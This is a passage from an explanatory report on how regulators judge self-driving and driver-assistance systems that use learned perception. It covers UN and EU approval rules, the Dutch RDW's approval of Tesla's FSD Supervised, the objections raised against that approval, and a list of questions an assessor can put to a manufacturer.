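Manufacturers have considerable freedom in how they compare a self-driving vehicle with a careful driver. One proposal for the guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept that favours no technology. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply the concept, taking account of national differences. They could use a model of a reference driver, rules about good driving behaviour, or a combination, with no presumption that any one approach is better.

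The reaction time assumed for the reference driver can decide whether an ADS does better or worse in the comparison. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 7 m/s². A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after about 24 m. One who takes a full second hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. An ADS that hits the pedestrian at 15 km/h does worse than the first driver and better than the second. An assessor should ask where the reaction time came from, and whether the manufacturer chose it before or after seeing the test results.

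Crash statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car that merely matches them may be less safe than a competent and careful driver. If such a driver caused deaths half as often as the average, a fleet would need to drive about 550 million miles without a death to show it was as safe, twice the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for average drivers. Under the proposed guidance, manufacturers should select, process and interpret data on driver populations appropriately, which leaves the assessor to judge whether they have.

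The assessor must also be able to trace each claim to its evidence. Canada submitted a paper on this, *Verification of traceability of safety claims*, to the drafting group on 17 November 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists it with the papers for the group's December meeting in Tokyo. A second Canadian paper at that meeting dealt with aligning the assessment of safety cases in the two UN texts. A traceability check has to compare the numbers in each claim with those in its evidence. An assessor who only confirmed that every claim had a test attached would have missed the mismatch between SMIRK's 99% requirement and its 97% pass mark.

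### Tests by the manufacturer and the assessor

According to GlobalAutoRegs, GTR 26 requires manufacturers to validate the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The simulation must also meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs records that in June 2026 the drafters proposed amendments, including a new paragraph that requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. The text that WP.29 established includes these amendments.

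The list of limitations could be the most informative part of the file for assessing perception. If the manufacturer records that a simulator is adequate for testing braking but not detection, the assessor can reject any claim about missed pedestrians that relies on that simulator.

The assessor may then run confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the test scenarios depend on the ADS feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also use the system description and the safety claims to choose them. The tests can cover conditions inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and can be run in simulation if they stay within the toolchain's capabilities.

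These tests are too few to establish a failure rate. After 20 clean runs past a dummy pedestrian, the failure rate in such encounters could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The tests mainly check whether the car behaves as the documents describe. If the safety case limits the car to light fog, a run in thicker fog shows whether the car detects that it has left its ODD. If the safety case relies on radar when the camera fails, the assessor can cover the camera to test this.

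The assessor needs a good description of the system to choose such tests well. Someone who knew only that SMIRK "detects pedestrians" would probably test it with an adult in everyday clothes. The record of results by type of pedestrian would give the assessor reason to test it with a road worker instead.

### Recording and reporting after sale

The car must carry a data storage system for automated driving, and the manufacturer must monitor the fleet after approval. Sandhu and colleagues list events the manufacturer must report, including collisions, operation outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. It must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year.

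A May 2026 proposal for the GTR made it mandatory to record camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs describes this version, but the responsible working party adopted a later revision. Seven seconds would have covered the entire Tempe sequence, in which the sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Images are especially valuable for an end-to-end system, which may produce no list of objects to record. The Commission had submitted a separate proposal on data storage for such systems in March 2025.

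The recorder saves an event only if something triggers it, such as a collision or emergency braking. A near miss with an undetected pedestrian may not trigger the recorder, and the manufacturer would then have no event to report.

Some rules on recording are also unfinished. A UK paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists open questions about what the system must record and report after it stops the car because of a fault, a collision or an exit from its ODD. The drafting group has three more years to work on such matters.

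### Redundancy, perception and AI in the UN texts

The June amendments to the GTR require a description of how the ADS responds to failures. They list fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems and removal of the automated function as possible responses. Because these are alternatives, the provision does not require a manufacturer to combine camera and lidar or to build two decision channels. A maker of camera-only cars could describe a different fallback and defend it in the safety case.

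The provision also concerns failures, but a detector can miss a pedestrian while every component works as designed. The guidance separates failure situations from nominal and critical ones, so an assessor should look for missed detections in all three. Otherwise, a manufacturer might describe in detail what happens when a camera breaks but say little about what happens when a working camera faces low sun.

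The main requirement for perception is that the car avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects. Neither Inside Global Tech nor Sandhu and colleagues mentions a minimum detection range or a maximum miss rate for a network in describing the rules. If the manufacturer sets those figures itself, the assessor has to check how it calculated them from stopping distances and tolerable crash rates.

Lawmakers, like engineers who try to specify a pedestrian, can find it hard to define what a car must detect. In May 2026 Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. Experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether the wider definition would require a car to respond to insects, and the expert group postponed the question to its July meeting.

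Sandhu and colleagues report one provision specifically on AI, an assumption that the software will not keep learning in the vehicle in a way that changes how it drives. Their heading calls this a prohibition, which is stronger than an assumption. The difference may be small in practice, because once a network changed its own weights, its safety case would describe a version that no longer exists. The assumption does not rule out retraining the network at the factory and sending it to cars as a software update. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) shows that OICA and CLEPA, the industry associations for carmakers and suppliers, asked in December 2025 for clarification of the draft's statement on AI. The treatment of end-to-end systems is also still under discussion, following a proposal from Japan.

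The framework seems not to require mathematical proof. GlobalAutoRegs' description of the GTR lists only the three kinds of testing as methods, and the two law-firm accounts do not mention formal verification. The framework probably permits proof, since a safety case can draw on many kinds of evidence and the manufacturer designs the argument. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. A conditional proof about lane keeping would fit into a safety case alongside the required tests.

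### The EU's own regulation

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport along a predefined route between hubs, and automated valet parking. The EU has since amended it, and applicants must now use the consolidated version of 24 March 2026. The table compares the original text's approach with that of the UN framework.

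| | UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | EU Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Those that drive themselves within an ODD, including Level 3 cars that may hand back to a driver | Fully automated vehicles in the three listed uses |
| Safety benchmark | A competent and careful human driver | No higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations |
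| Main evidence | Audited safety management, a safety case and three kinds of testing | Performance requirements and tests, supplemented by documents on safety management, design and validation |
| After approval | Monitoring, recorded data, event reports and annual reports | Monitoring and reports on safety in use |

The EU benchmark refers to the overall level of risk, so gains for one group can offset losses for another. Suppose manually driven vehicles would have hit 98 people on foot and 2 in wheelchairs over some distance. An ADS that hit 49 and 4 could meet the benchmark because it cut the total by almost half, even though it doubled the number of wheelchair users hit. Comparing the ADS with a careful driver in each type of encounter would reveal that increase, but only if the types included encounters with wheelchair users.

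Under the 2022 text, the application starts with an information document. In it, the manufacturer describes the ODD, the system's functions, its control units, sensors and maps, and the connections between them. The manufacturer also gives specifications for normal and emergency operation, with acceptance criteria and a demonstration of compliance. The safety concept section contains a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, an outline of the software architecture, and an explanation of how the design handles faults, disturbances and conditions beyond the ODD. Another section covers the manufacturer's own validation, including how it selected the scenarios and which tools it used.

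An approval authority or its technical service then assesses the vehicle against the technical requirements. As part of this, it must judge whether the safety concept deals with the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks, and evaluate the manufacturer's validation results, especially those from simulation.

These documents describe the vehicle in more detail than the network. For the software architecture, the text suggests a block diagram, and a diagram with one box labelled "pedestrian detection" could be enough. The text also calls for a "general explanation" of the main safety provisions. The entries on components, architecture and the safety concept do not mention training images, labels or weights. An assessor who wants the dataset record would have to request it as part of the evidence that the safety concept works.

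The definitions directly cover missed pedestrians. Like the ISO standards, the regulation treats hazards that arise without a fault as a separate category, which it calls "operational safety", and it gives false and missed detections as examples. It lists fog, rain, shadows and sunlight among the disturbances, and low sun that blinds a camera among the critical scenarios. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss a missed detection just because nothing was broken.

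The regulation also defines a software identification number, which the manufacturer assigns to represent the software relevant to the approval. The number helps an authority identify which version it approved, but unlike a fingerprint calculated from the weights file, it does not by itself show whether a car contains different weights. The definition of a vehicle type also leaves open whether retraining creates a new type. Vehicles belong to the same type if they do not differ in essential aspects, such as the design of the ADS or features that significantly influence its performance. A retrained detector may have the same design but perform very differently on one group of people.

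EU approval lets the manufacturer sell the vehicle, but member states keep the right to regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in traffic.

### How the AI Act reaches vehicles

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, but most of them do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The Act lists the main vehicle laws, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, in section B of its Annex I, which covers products that keep their own approval systems. When the Commission writes new rules under these laws for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

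A carmaker therefore does not take its pedestrian detector through a separate AI Act assessment. The Act should affect the detector later, through changes to the vehicle rules. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes new rules under Article 11(2) of Regulation 2019/2144, the provision under which it adopted Regulation 2022/1426. The requirement that training and test data be relevant and sufficiently representative would fill the largest gap in the 2022 documentation list. But the Commission does not have to copy the Act's requirements, so the vehicle rules may turn out weaker or more specific.

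The *Position Paper on artificial intelligence* (2025) from CLEPA, the suppliers' association, called for the EU and UN to coordinate their work to avoid duplicate or conflicting requirements.

### Does approval settle whether the car is safe?

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU's regulation does not. Eriksson builds on an established account of why algorithms are hard to inspect, adding a reason that applies to vehicles. Some behaviour emerges only when the system interacts with an open physical environment, so nobody can fully observe it in a laboratory.

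Eriksson identifies three ways the regulation deals with the uncertainty. It limits where the system may drive, through the operational design domain (ODD). It uses scenarios to test the behaviour of the whole system instead of examining how its components work. And it moves part of the assessment onto the road, through road tests and surveillance after sale, so testing and deployment are no longer separate stages. Eriksson sees the result as a continuing experiment on the public, because the approval process never resolves the uncertainty and regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology.

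The Commission argues in the regulation's preamble that automated driving systems are too complex for performance requirements and tests to be sufficient on their own. It therefore also requires documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, as well as data from use on the road. On this account, the manufacturer has to demonstrate safety before sale, and monitoring supplements that demonstration.

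The documentation package weakens Eriksson's second point because it requires the manufacturer to describe sensors, architecture and responses to failure. An assessor can ask what happens when the lidar stops working without waiting for it to happen in a scenario. Eriksson is largely right about the network itself. A block diagram does not explain why a detector misses a road worker, and no manufacturer could fully explain it even if a regulator demanded it. Regulators could still ask for more than they did in 2022, such as the miss rate for each group of pedestrians and how often two channels fail together.

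The claim about uncertainty is also correct, but given the limits of test driving, it would hold for almost any rules that allowed driverless cars. Regulators can control how many people are exposed while the uncertainty remains. If tests have shown only that a car injures a pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters, a fleet with a million encounters a year could injure up to ten people annually. A first deployment limited to 50,000 encounters a year would be expected to injure at most one person every two years. The ODD and the restriction to particular uses can limit exposure, but neither sets a numerical limit.

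Eriksson's comparison with an experiment also suggests a way to judge the reporting rules. An experiment must measure the outcome of interest, which for perception is the share of people the car detects too late. Reports of collisions and emergency manoeuvres count only some of those cases. If an authority accepts that part of the evidence will come from public roads, it could require the manufacturer, as a condition of approval, to label a random sample of ordinary recordings and report how many people the system missed.

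## How authorities judge the evidence in practice

Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no authority has used it to approve a car. But the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has already judged a driving system that depends largely on learned models, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The system steers, brakes and starts manoeuvres by itself, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible, so it is driver assistance, not an ADS.

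### The legal basis

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. According to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026), the approval falls under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance systems. In the regulation's original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an authority audits the manufacturer's documents and safety management, the car is tested on a track and public roads, and the manufacturer reports on the system's performance after sale.

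In that text, the section on manoeuvres that the system starts by itself was empty and marked "reserved". Tesla's system makes such manoeuvres in towns and on rural roads, and the driver's hands can be off the wheel. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, argued in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) that this appears to go beyond what even the next planned amendments to Regulation 171 would allow.

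RDW therefore also relied on Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, an exemption procedure. Until the EU decides, an approval under Article 39 is valid only in the country that grants it, although other member states may recognise it sooner. RDW points out that Ford used the same article for hands-free driving on motorways.

Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to declare the highest speed at which the car can avoid a standing or crossing pedestrian without the driver's help, but sets no minimum distance for detecting one. The car must then behave as required in at least 90% of the matching tests. Nine successes in ten would be enough, but with so few tests the true failure rate could be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). The regulation allows this uncertainty because the driver is expected to step in.

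### What RDW examined

After a parliamentary debate in June, the authority, RDW, described its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million km that test vehicles had driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

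The investigation was substantial, but RDW published the amount of testing and not the results. Its account omits the number of failed runs, the car's performance with pedestrians at night and the size of the difference between the two groups of cars. The comparison also depends on who was driving. If trained testers supervised the system while ordinary owners drove the other cars, the testers might have had fewer crashes regardless of the software.

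The 1.8 million km is also too short a distance to show that a fleet does no worse than ordinary traffic, even if nobody was hurt. At the American injury rate in the RAND report, that would take about 6 million km without an injury.

By June, nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. If that means no injuries, the injury rate is probably below one per 8 million km, which would be a good result. But RDW did not define a relevant incident or say how much of the distance was driven with the system switched on.

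RDW's conclusion became more cautious between April and June. It first stated that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", and later that the system was "at least as safe". RDW credited driver monitoring in both statements, so neither is a finding that the car's perception is reliable.

### Secrecy and pressure

RDW says it cannot always publish details because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. According to Reuters, Tesla had pressed the authority since late 2024 to keep documents about the safety review secret. Regulation 171 lets a manufacturer keep its detailed safety analysis and show it to the authority on site, so outsiders may not be able to get it from the authority.

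Reuters also obtained emails between Tesla and regulators in seven countries, summarised in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). Manufacturers pay for these reviews in Europe. In April 2025 Tesla disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months' work and said it would not pay until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority could reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to watch the tests, and RDW offered to monitor some tests remotely.

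The emails show a weakness in the arrangement, because the company under review can dispute the cost of each extra check. Nothing in them shows that RDW changed a result or ignored a failure.

Tesla also gave Dutch and Swedish regulators its self-published safety statistics, which independent researchers consider misleading, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). Tesla's leaders have cited such figures as proof that the system is up to ten times safer than human drivers. RDW told Reuters that it had not relied on the statistics and had done its own extensive testing. That is consistent with RDW's June account, which describes European test data, whereas the disputed statistics came from the United States.

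### Objections and replies

ETSC mainly objects that no public evidence supports RDW's claim that correct use of the system "makes a positive contribution to road safety". It cites 2024 research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. ETSC wants proof of a benefit beyond what the emergency braking and lane-keeping aids already required by EU law provide. RDW may have such proof, since it compared the system with recent Teslas that meet those rules, but it has not published the figures.

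ETSC also asked how RDW had dealt with two American investigations. In one, NHTSA is examining whether the system fails to detect when its cameras work badly, for example in glare, or fails to warn the driver. In the other, it is examining whether the system runs red lights. RDW replied that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. If so, Tesla cannot use its American mileage as evidence for the European version either. RDW did not say in its reply whether it had tested the European version in glare.

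Another objection is that some drivers trust the system too much. ETSC's letter to transport ministers, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), notes that the NTSB linked overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal crashes. Regulation 171 also warns that drivers supervise a better system less closely.

Better software may not improve safety if it makes drivers less attentive. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km and an attentive driver fails to correct one error in 1,000. One error then goes uncorrected every million km. If a better system makes an error only every 10,000 km, but its more relaxed driver fails to correct one in 100, the rate is the same. RDW responds that cameras and other sensors check that the driver is watching the road and can take the wheel. ETSC accepts that monitoring reduces the risk but wants evidence from months of ordinary use.

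Other regulators were divided. In emails quoted in Reuters' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*, Nordic officials questioned hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h and asked how the car would respond to moose. A Danish official wrote that the cars "did perform very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour. A drive like this can reveal an obvious fault, but it is weak evidence of reliability. Even 100 encounters with pedestrians without a mistake would be consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

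Tesla's most concrete response has been to change the product. Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, reported in October that Tesla had offered to rename the system. RDW has approved the new name. In November, RDW also approved Tesla's request to cut the margin by which the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, that lowers the top speed from 75 to 55 km/h. With the reaction time and braking used in the earlier examples, the distance at which the car must recognise a pedestrian falls from about 37 m to 21 m, with no improvement in the network.

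### The EU vote

The approval will cover the whole EU only if a committee of member states votes for it. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that 12 of the 27 member states had endorsed the system by late November, three short of the number needed. A country that has endorsed the system at home is not bound to vote for it in the committee.

The committee discussed the application at two meetings without voting. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, reports that the draft agenda for the next meeting is the first to include a possible vote. The outcome is still uncertain. According to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the European Commission has confirmed that the system needs further safety-related changes before it can be approved across the EU.

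The vote will also affect other manufacturers. If the EU authorises the system, Article 40 of the same regulation requires the Commission to start adapting the rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC objects that the committee would in effect decide policy on hands-free driving in towns at closed meetings, where outside groups have no formal chance to comment.

### Auditing a learned system under Regulation 171

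Some of the regulation's requirements fit a learned system poorly. For example, the manufacturer must list every input and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. An engineer can do this in one sentence for a speed sensor. But for a camera that feeds a large neural network, the effect of each pixel depends on all the others, so no short description would help an assessor predict what the car will do.

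The authority must also judge whether the manufacturer's explanation of its safety strategy is "understandable, logical". This is a sensible test of a design that engineers wrote by hand, but a clear explanation of a neural network may not match what the network computes. The same is true of the text explanations that some driving models generate.

The authority checks the safety concept by simulating a failure in at least one unit, but the regulation rules out checking several simultaneous failures this way. The check therefore excludes common-cause failures, such as dirt on several cameras. The authority can still examine poor visibility in its other tests, and the manufacturer must describe how the system copes with bad weather.

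The minimum report after sale includes serious crashes, distance driven and how often the system switched itself off, but not how often a driver braked or steered to correct it. If the network misses a pedestrian and the driver stops in time, the error may never appear in a report. RDW has changed reporting from yearly to monthly, but the reports will still omit driver corrections unless RDW and Tesla agree to add them.

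Software updates are another difficulty. The day before the approval, Elon Musk announced a coming version with ten times as many parameters, according to The Next Web (2026). Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of relevant changes, and the authority decides whether they need new tests. To decide well, it has to understand how the manufacturer compares a new network with the old one. Yet in the emails Lambert describes, an RDW employee told Tesla that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" at a meeting about software updates, and did not question Tesla's process. One email does not establish how RDW assessed any particular update, but the subject needed close attention.

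### The missing frame of reference

RDW had no agreed international method for auditing how a company develops a learned system. The United Kingdom and Germany had raised this problem at WP.29 in March 2025. In their proposal, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), they stated that the bodies that test and approve vehicles "lack a frame of reference" for checking how companies develop AI for safety-critical functions. They also warned that general AI laws might not suit vehicles.

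WP.29 set up a group, originally planned to last one year, to review existing standards and research and write guidance on good practice. When WP.29 revised the group's terms in March 2026, Sweden's representative pointed out that authorities would still need to know how to assess the use of AI. The group's mandate now runs for another year, with a formal document due in June 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that at a July 2026 meeting the chairs supported reworking the draft because of its structure and because it mixed core concepts with particular implementations.

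Regulation 185 could therefore be in force for several months before the guidance appears. Even then, guidance on good practice may show assessors what a careful developer does without stating how much evidence is enough.

End-to-end systems are a particular concern, and in October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group on automated driving examine them separately. GlobalAutoRegs summarises three concerns along with the benefits Japan sees, such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps.

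Assessors have limited visibility into how the system reaches a decision, since it may output no object list to check. Results are also hard to reproduce. If a car brakes late in one run and on time in the next, a single pass or failure is weak evidence, so assessors have to repeat the same test many times. Finally, Japan expects accident investigators to struggle to find root causes.

Japan proposed to identify the main issues, then discuss possible requirements for end-to-end systems, and only then consider amending the rules. This order is reasonable because regulators who write a requirement too early might demand explanations that do not reflect the network's behaviour. Until then, authorities will have to judge these systems under the general rules.

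### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects once the vehicles are in use. The agency can therefore use evidence from real failures, as in its inquiry into Tesla's cameras, but by then the public has been exposed to them.

In July 2026 NHTSA began updating its guidance on automated driving. The guidance is voluntary, so a manufacturer could sell a car without following it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency plans to publish drafts topic by topic and then combine them. The proposed topics include safety cases, safety management, testing methods, remote assistance, and monitoring after deployment. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended.

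China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that China's first compulsory safety requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, announced in August 2026, will take effect on 1 July 2027. Level 4 vehicles drive themselves in designated environments without human input. The rules require the system to be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver can take over and carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond.

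China's benchmark closely resembles the UN's "competent and careful" driver, so its assessors also need a way to compare a vehicle with such a driver. China gave its first Level 3 passenger vehicles conditional approval in 2025, without waiting for the standard.

### Who should review a safety case?

When NHTSA asked for comments on the draft GTR 26 in January 2026, much of the disagreement concerned outside review. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, supported safety cases but warned that without independent assessment they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with a manufacturer writing the argument, judging it sufficient and releasing the car. It suggested that NHTSA could direct the evaluation itself or require independent experts to do so.

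It also asked that companies report the miles driven with the system engaged, because a crash rate cannot be calculated from crash counts alone. In its 2024 survey of American adults, 79% supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver. Such a test would measure perception directly instead of inferring it from how the car drives.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers, supported the UN text but opposed a review before sale in the United States. It argued that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the text requires. It also argued that long reviews would delay technology that could save lives, and that detailed documentation rules could slow software improvements. The Alliance preferred clear safety objectives that companies could meet in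 their own way, with audits of their documents and enforcement after sale.

It also feared that safety documents would expose trade secrets and become evidence in lawsuits. This concern is realistic, and SMIRK's industrial partners had a similar one. If engineers expect a court to treat every doubt they record as an admission, they may record fewer, which would make a safety case less useful to reviewers.

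The claim about capacity is also credible, since the British and German proposal described much the same shortage. But it is a weak reason to drop the review, because a regulator needs similar expertise to investigate a learned system after a crash has already hurt people. The Alliance also objects that nobody can yet measure the performance of a competent and careful driver, but the standard it prefers, the absence of unreasonable risk, does not give an assessor a number either.

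Flexibility is most defensible in the choice of methods. A company that verifies part of its network and another that relies on a second sensor should both be able to make their case. Authorities can allow this without letting either company decide alone whether its evidence is sufficient. The Dutch case shows that an authority's review persuades outsiders only if they can see some of the results.

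### Questions for the manufacturer

An assessor who has no agreed method can still ask for specific evidence.

1. **Which software produced each result, and which software will the cars run?** If the versions differ, ask which tests the team repeated and whether the new network misses anyone the old one detected.
2. **In how many encounters did the system recognise a person too late?** Ask for separate counts by lighting, weather and type of pedestrian. Total distance driven does not answer this.
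3. **How often did drivers correct the system, and what would have happened otherwise?** The team can replay these cases in simulation, if it has shown that the simulator is suitable.
4. **What happens when low sun or dirt affects several cameras at once?** Ask to see how quickly the car notices and how much time the driver has to respond. For a car without a driver, ask what takes over.
5. **Who drove the cars in each comparison, and where?** Results from Dutch roads with trained drivers may not apply to owners on icy roads in Finland.
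6. **How attentive are ordinary owners after several months?** Ask for measured reaction times, including for drivers who are holding a phone.
7. **Can the team reproduce its worst failure?** Choose one from the test records and ask for repeated runs on the same data. If the records contain no failures, ask how hard the team searched.
8. **Who outside the company has checked the results, and what may they publish?** An authority could release failure counts without revealing the network's design.
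9. **What result after sale would make the company restrict or withdraw the system?** Ask for a number before approval, so that nobody can adjust the limit once the first reports arrive.
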